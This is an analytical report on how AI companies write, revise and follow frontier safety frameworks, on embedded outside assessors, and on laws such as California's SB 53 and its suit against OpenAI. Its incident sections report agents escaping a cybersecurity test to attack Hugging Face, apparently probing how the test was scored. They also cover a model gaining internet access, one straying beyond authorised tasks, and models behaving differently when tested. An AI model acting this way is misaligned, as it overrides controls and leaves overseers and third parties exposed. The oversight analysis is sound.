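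*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

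METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

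| Reviewer | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Not specified in the policy | Nearly complete report and answers to some questions | Reviewer publishes freely, apart from confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Unclear | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Unclear | Versions of the model and records from one large training run | Reports to come |
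| Transluce | OpenAI covers computing and facilities but pays no fee | A few models, selected tests and records | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Unclear | Internal models and systems | Some findings, as the work progresses |

These agreements do not give the assessors the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with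 the most to report.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more critical, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what is investigated. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Its objection is strongest on access to evidence and staff, and weaker on the screening of assessors, since any company would want to check people before showing them its most valuable models.

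These terms are still much better than the ones outsiders had in June. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public what they were unable to examine, so people should at least be able to tell when an assessment was heavily restricted.

### Whether the texts are good

Checks on a frontier safety framework can examine whether the text is good, whether the company follows it, and whether the company's models became less dangerous. A company may ignore a good text or faithfully follow a weak one, and neither case settles the third question.

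*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the texts. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a hypothetical company that copied the best practice in the twelve texts on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot just by copying their competitors.

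| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from other industries. They have fewer examples to follow for estimating the risk from a new kind of AI system. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance, which matters because a framework built around biology and cyberattacks may not help a company notice other threats. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

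These results look very different from METR's count, in which all twelve policies had accountability provisions. Both can be correct because METR recorded whether a policy addressed accountability at all, while Stelling and colleagues looked for particular practices, such as having an executive responsible for risk.

The percentages depend heavily on the criteria chosen. Someone who cared more about clear capability thresholds than about organisational structure might rank the companies differently. The researchers all worked at SaferAI when they did the study, and they based their criteria on an earlier proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, had written with others. They concede that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They have published their reasons for all 780 scores, so companies can point to any they think are wrong.

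Anthropic's score of 34% rates what the company wrote, not how many of its promises it keeps or how much risk it removes. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

### Whether the companies followed them

Outsiders can check some promises about timing, because releases and reports have public dates. That is how journalists noticed the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most other promises, outsiders rely on the company to admit that it fell short.

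In October 2024, Anthropic reported four shortfalls from the first year of its safety framework. The most important one for safety was probably that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N sampling, in which they let it try a task several times and keep the best attempt.

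A test that gives a model only one attempt at each task can greatly understate how capable the model would be for an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps systematically. It also said that its internal capability report had already disclosed the limitations, so the people deciding on the release could have known about them months before the public did. The disclosure was honest, but Anthropic decided what counted as a shortfall and how serious each one was.

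The yearly third-party review of Anthropic's procedures could establish whether the company ran its tests on time and whether the right people approved the results, but not whether they were good tests.

### Whether the risk went down

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why the third question is the hardest. Agents, or models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

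Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that matches safeguards to measured capability has this basic weakness, because a company that measures too low may follow its rules and still leave out the protection it needs. OpenAI's framework did not clearly require safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a test of this kind, so the incident is not clear evidence of a breach, but it is much better evidence that compliance would not have been enough. California has sued OpenAI over this and other incidents, and a court may take a different view of the company's duties.

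OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or word fragment) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This requires roughly 20% more computing power, a substantial expense for training runs this large. To judge how well the monitoring works, an assessor would also want to know how many harmful actions it catches and misses.

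Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated the incident as outside reviewers. METR reported in August that hundreds of the agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to want to understand how the test was scored. Mother Jones notes that the investigators spent only six days on site and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators warned that the agents doing this analysis had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

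More access would have helped the investigators, but it would not have solved the whole problem. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The maker of COMPAS keeps its method secret, but an expert who saw the method could assess it. Rost argues that disclosure is much less effective for a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because even someone with the complete training records may not know how it would behave outside the test. His ratings of different oversight systems are one analyst's judgements, and he presents the pattern as a hypothesis, but it fits the assessors' plans. Apollo will study whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it, while METR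 will examine how a model behaved during one large training run. In both settings, a model may have less reason to think it is being tested.

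## How published promises are rewritten

Anyone who checks whether a company followed its frontier safety framework has to know which version was in force at the time. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since late February 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, uses the same phrase.

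Developers need to be able to amend these texts because their early guesses about danger may be wrong. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require them. But the same freedom lets a company remove a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a change corrects a wrong guess or avoids a commitment.

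### Who approves a change and who hears about it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under the policy. Anthropic promises to record the differences in a changelog and to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Customers got more notice of the latest revision to the usage policy, which Anthropic published at least twelve days before it took effect.

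OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's safety framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his delegate then decides whether to adopt them, just as they decide on releases. The chief executive can therefore loosen the framework that restrains his own release decisions, unless the board reverses him. OpenAI commits to reviewing the text at least once a year.

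| | Google's AI Principles of 2018 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change | No stated procedure | Chief executive or his delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board, in consultation with the Trust |
| Promised notice | None | None | Publication by the day the change takes effect |
| Promised record | None | None, though the 2025 version has a changelog | Changelog |

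When Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, journalists identified what was missing by comparing the page with an archived copy. A complete and candid changelog spares readers that work. OpenAI's changelog of April 2025 has twelve entries, some of them blunt, such as "Deprioritize safety drills". In 2023, OpenAI had planned to hold these drills every year.

Other changelog entries are less helpful. Four begin with the word "Clarify", including the one for a new permission to adjust safeguards when a rival is careless. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also planned to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for each kind of misuse. The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI might do if it planned to release a model's weights. The changelog describes this part of the revision as "more detail on our capability elicitation approach".

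Anthropic's changelog is usually more detailed, but its entry for version 3.0, the biggest change, is only two sentences. In it, Anthropic calls the new version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic did describe the main change clearly in the policy's introduction.

### Two changes side by side

Two of the most important amendments concern what a developer must do when its rivals are less careful.

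| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: it could deploy a model only if the model scored medium or below after safeguards, whatever rivals did | 2025: if a rival is careless, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Anthropic | 2024: "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | 2026, on its recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

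OpenAI may use its clause only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

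Suppose a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and its only protection is training to refuse such requests. OpenAI sells an equally capable model protected by refusal training, a classifier and identity checks. OpenAI might drop the identity checks, reasoning that a terrorist would use the rival's model anyway. It would have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

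The reasoning works only if the two models are about equally useful to the terrorist. If OpenAI's model were clearly better, weakening its safeguards would add to the danger. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is also easy to meet when the rival has almost none. The limit on overall risk is much stronger, but OpenAI decides whether it has respected that limit.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under this clause, but rivals can also influence its decisions without one. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient. The three conditions do not clearly apply in that case, though readers might still learn of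 the rival's influence because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

### What Anthropic replaced in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the best state-backed attackers could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels proposed by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development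 work, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish the results in Risk Reports. It expects to lead the industry in such practices but does not guarantee how safe its models will be.

Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public and keep old versions online. It will also try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it. Some goals are fairly easy to check. One is for Anthropic's own testers to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. The goal of reaching an "unprecedented" level of security is much harder to grade.

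The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A. They depend on what competitors are doing and, in most cases, on whether a model is "highly capable", which roughly means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
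| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

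The last row is not in Anthropic's own table, but it follows from the other rows. It covers the situation in which a promise to pause would probably matter most. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer has to match the others before going ahead.

OpenAI's normal requirements stay in place if it cannot establish what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is similarly unsure about its rivals. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

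### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone cannot produce the result that all of them want. The argument has five steps:

1. The total risk of a catastrophe depends on several developers.
2. Society should care about that total, not only about one company's share of it.
3. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.
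4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
5. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe, so Anthropic should not promise one regardless of what others do.

Focusing on the total risk from all developers is open to dispute, because a company is normally responsible for the harm its own product does, even if a competitor's product would have done the same. Anthropic partly accepts this and promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. If it relies partly on the comparison with other companies while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

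The argument depends on the claim about pace. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to about 5.9%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the risk from each of the other three rose from 2% to at least 2.7%. That might happen if the example of the company that paused had been restraining them, or if its safety research had been protecting their models.

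If the company that paused had been safer from the start, with a risk of 1%, a rise to just over 2.3% at each of the others would cancel out the benefit. The argument is therefore stronger for a company that really is safer than its competitors. These figures are invented, and Anthropic gives none of its own, but they show that the conclusion depends on how much competitors would change their behaviour.

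Anthropic's chief executive has since given an argument for the other side. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leading company might slow its competitors by pausing, at least for a while. He also argues that a leader has more power to pull the others towards good practices, and it could lose that position during a long pause.

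How much safety research a company loses by pausing depends on what it pauses. A developer that stopped all work and sales would soon have trouble paying its researchers, but one that only postponed its next large training run could keep studying and selling its existing models.

Even if the argument is correct, it justifies an exception for careless rivals better than it justifies removing the general promise. OpenAI has such an exception, and so did Anthropic's 2024 policy, which reserved the right in a footnote to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's description of the old policy as applying "without regard to" other developers is therefore too strong. The important change in 2026 was that Anthropic made this exception the starting point of its policy.

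### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

Transformer headlined its article on version 3.0 *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics accuse Anthropic of making a promise for when safety and competition would conflict, then withdrawing it as that conflict approached.

In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break the promise. Breaking it would have meant training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards while the old policy was in force. Anthropic changed the policy first, using a procedure it had already published. It also wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while others continued without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

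But a promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing becomes hard. If the company can withdraw the promise once it expects to have to pause, outsiders can rely on it only while it is easy to keep. The timing makes this worse, because Anthropic was by then struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

Some people may have joined Anthropic because of the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. An engineer who gave the pause commitment as the reason would have a reasonable complaint about the change, even though the board followed the amendment procedure.

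Anthropic also deserves some credit for candour. If the company no longer believed it would pause alone, leaving the promise in the policy would have misled people more than removing it did. In return, the public got Risk Reports and a roadmap, which reveal more about Anthropic's actual precautions than a promise to have adequate ones. These documents make it easier to see how dangerous the models are, but they do not oblige Anthropic to pause.

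### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

On 2 April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that Appendix A does not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This restored the possibility of a pause but did not restore the obligation to pause. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification, which is fair, since it could already choose to pause without a policy provision allowing it.

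Two of the later revisions are harder to classify. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and explained in the changelog that it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". The two wordings differ in both the help the model gives and the damage it makes possible:

| | February 2026 | After the May revision |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | It can significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | It can take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
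| Possible damage | Far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model that saved such a team months of work but could not replace the specialist would probably have crossed only the old threshold. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross only the new one. The revision therefore made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another, and neither effect is listed in the changelog.

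In July, Anthropic decided that if AI tools merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, this would not count as acceleration that crosses its threshold for automated research. It explained its reasoning unusually well. But the definition of a highly capable model now depends on the same threshold, so the decision also affects when Anthropic must delay under Appendix A. Even with a clear lead and tools responsible for half of all progress, the company could go ahead without a strong safety argument as long as overall progress had not sped up and the tools could not replace its whole research staff. The changelog does not mention this effect, so readers have to follow the definition from one part of the policy to another to notice that a promise has changed.

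### OpenAI's unpublished rewrite

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document that dated largely from 2023. OpenAI said the tighter measures were not solely a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

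No rewritten version appears to be public as of the start of December 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the announcement of the April 2025 text. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model's predecessor had been rated High. A new framework could keep the same labels, so the ratings alone do not show which text OpenAI was using.

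If the April 2025 text is still in force, OpenAI has released two models at the Critical level without the update it had expected to make before reaching that level. It adopted stricter safeguards in the meantime and may have written detailed internal rules for them, but the public has to judge the releases against a text that OpenAI has already decided to replace.

In its framework for regulators, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as intended partly to reflect the company's "evolving practices". A document that follows a company's practices shows what the company does now, but is much less useful for predicting what it will refuse to do when a release is at stake.

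### Pauses at the companies' own discretion

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in three cases where no written rule clearly required it.

| Decision | Reason | Length | Was there a written rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | 11 days | The framework called for a review of the safeguards, not a halt |
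| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | The planned October release did not go ahead | Possibly, under the general requirement for sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic delays its next generation of models, November | More time for alignment and security | At least six weeks | No |

The September halt went further than OpenAI's framework requires. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the 2025 text commits it to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient.

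The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. The framework lists reliably following instructions as one of the claims that could show a dangerous model is safe enough. If OpenAI had rated the model Critical, a failure to follow instructions reliably could have been a reason under the framework to hold it back.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and wants other companies to delay too. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covered the announcement on 30 November. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that Amodei called the delay preventive and may extend it, and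 that smaller-scale research continues.

These decisions give some support to the view that written pause rules were unnecessary. The companies stopped for reasons that capability thresholds cover poorly, such as a model's behaviour during training. A company that waited for a threshold to require a pause might have carried on in September. Anthropic is not known to have stopped any training run because of its old promise.

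However, a pause rule can work without ever causing a pause, because a company that expects to have to stop without adequate safeguards will prepare them in time. Anthropic counts this pressure among the successes of its earlier policies and says it wants the roadmap to have the same effect.

The pauses are better evidence that restraint depends on goodwill. The public hears when a company stops, but not when it considers stopping and continues. OpenAI had strong reasons to act after its agents had attacked another company, and it could keep selling Astra while it held back the successor. No company is known to have lost its lead because of any of the three decisions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

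Anthropic's delay also complicates its February argument. The company decided that slowing down alone was worthwhile, even though competitors might not follow. This is consistent with the policy, in which Anthropic warned against promising to pause regardless of what others do but did not claim that every delay is harmful. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

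The size of the voluntary steps suggests that competition limits them. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capabilities research on that model's successors. Amodei suggested that a law binding every developer start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. OpenAI takes a similar view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through collective action among the laboratories, combined with government intervention.

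Amodei calls Anthropic's measures voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, staff have little basis for challenging a departure from them. If pretraining started in mid-December, it would contradict what Amodei had told the public, but an engineer who saw it could not report it as a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the yearly third-party review would not have to examine it.

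## From voluntary promise to legal duty

For years, the ban on deceiving customers was almost the only legal means of enforcing American companies' AI principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The states have similar laws.

Privacy policies show how the rule can make a voluntary promise binding. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, a website host, of disclosing personal information that it had told members it would not share without permission. No general law had required GeoCities to make that promise, but the promise was specific enough for the FTC to allege that it was false. GeoCities settled the case.

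Most of Google's 2018 AI principles would have been hard to enforce through a deception claim. Suppose a bank used a Google system that rejected more loan applicants from one ethnic group. To prove deception, a regulator would have had to show that customers reasonably understood Google's promise to avoid unfair bias as a guarantee about such results. Google could have replied that it had only stated an aim and had tried to meet it.

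Courts have been sympathetic to this kind of reply. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive publicly promoted the company's code of ethics, then resigned over breaches of it, and shareholders sued. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". Different laws protect investors and consumers, but a vague promise gives both groups little to rely on in court.

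Deception law also does little to stop a company from dropping a promise. When Google openly removed its weapons pledge in 2025, it did not mislead anyone about its new position. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a law firm's survey, calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models. As enacted, it gives a framework legal force in five steps:

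1. **Coverage.** The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
2. **Publication.** These large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and internal governance. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk.
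3. **Compliance.** They must follow their own framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do.
4. **Incident reports.** Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
5. **Penalties.** The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

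The duty to comply is the biggest change. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a filter on every model above its biological threshold, and staff switch the filter off for one group of customers for a month. Under deception law, the state would have to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people. Under SB 53, the state would only have to show that the framework required the filter and that the company had not kept it on, even if nobody was hurt.

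The penalty is small for companies of this size. The fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though a court might count several violations in a case like this.

The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, so a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage could meet the law's definition but not OpenAI's.

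The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury or a catastrophe, an incident generally counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk is materially higher. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face met that description.

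### What the law leaves to the company

The first public dispute over the duty to comply came within six weeks. OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous".

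The allegation remains unproven. Before 2026, it would have been a dispute about a company's consistency, but under SB 53, whether OpenAI broke the law could depend on what one sentence in the Preparedness Framework means.

A legal duty to keep their promises gives companies a reason to write clearly, so that staff know what they must do, but also a reason to promise less. An ambiguous sentence is easier to defend in court than a precise one. SB 53 also excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

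SB 53 lists the subjects a safety framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer could comply by choosing a very high threshold and modest safeguards, then following them faithfully. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an anonymous commentary on the dispute, slightly overstates this freedom when it argues that the law does not dictate what a safety plan must contain.

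A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The public may therefore not learn that a company has dropped a promise until several weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter, because the company promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers write the first draft. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators know too little to set detailed rules but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. They therefore recommend flexible requirements with close oversight, and want governments to build regulators' expertise urgently. California adopted the flexibility without much of the oversight. State officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but developers do not need the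 state's approval for their frameworks.

OpenAI's view of the law has changed. In August 2025, it asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). The final law lets the state accept compliance with designated federal rules, but only for incident reporting. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked legislators to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had previously opposed it.

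### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union created a legal duty first and then set out the details in a voluntary code. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

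A developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show this some other way. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level. This is close to an if-then commitment, although each company largely sets the level itself.

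The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California could impose for a single violation.

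| Law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft. Signatories also submit their framework and model reports | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
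| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits | From 2028 |

In June 2025, New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act closer to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

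Illinois's audits address a practical weakness in SB 53. If a developer quietly skips a required test, California may find out only if an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. An auditor with access to the records could find the omission earlier. The audits' value will depend largely on whether auditors judge the quality of the safeguards or only whether the company followed its own framework.

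### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The case shows that older laws may apply to conduct that SB 53 covers poorly. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

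The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. These alleged assurances are much easier to disprove than a promise to build AI safely. If OpenAI said it monitored all such tests and its monitoring was switched off, the statement was false. OpenAI might reply that it was describing its general practice or the safeguards on its public products, so the exact wording will matter a great deal.

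The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction does not identify these policies or mention the Preparedness Framework. A breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the older Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the penalties requested suggest that the state is relying on the Unfair Competition Law. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, not the $1 million available under SB 53, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

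The nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise. A public nuisance harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing did so, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of such tests. This theory has succeeded in California before, against manufacturers that promoted lead paint for use in homes. OpenAI could answer that it has since fixed the problem, and a court might hesitate to decide how a laboratory should run its experiments.

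The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each case as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. A California appeals court upheld penalties counted in roughly this way in 2022, when Johnson & Johnson was ordered to pay about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

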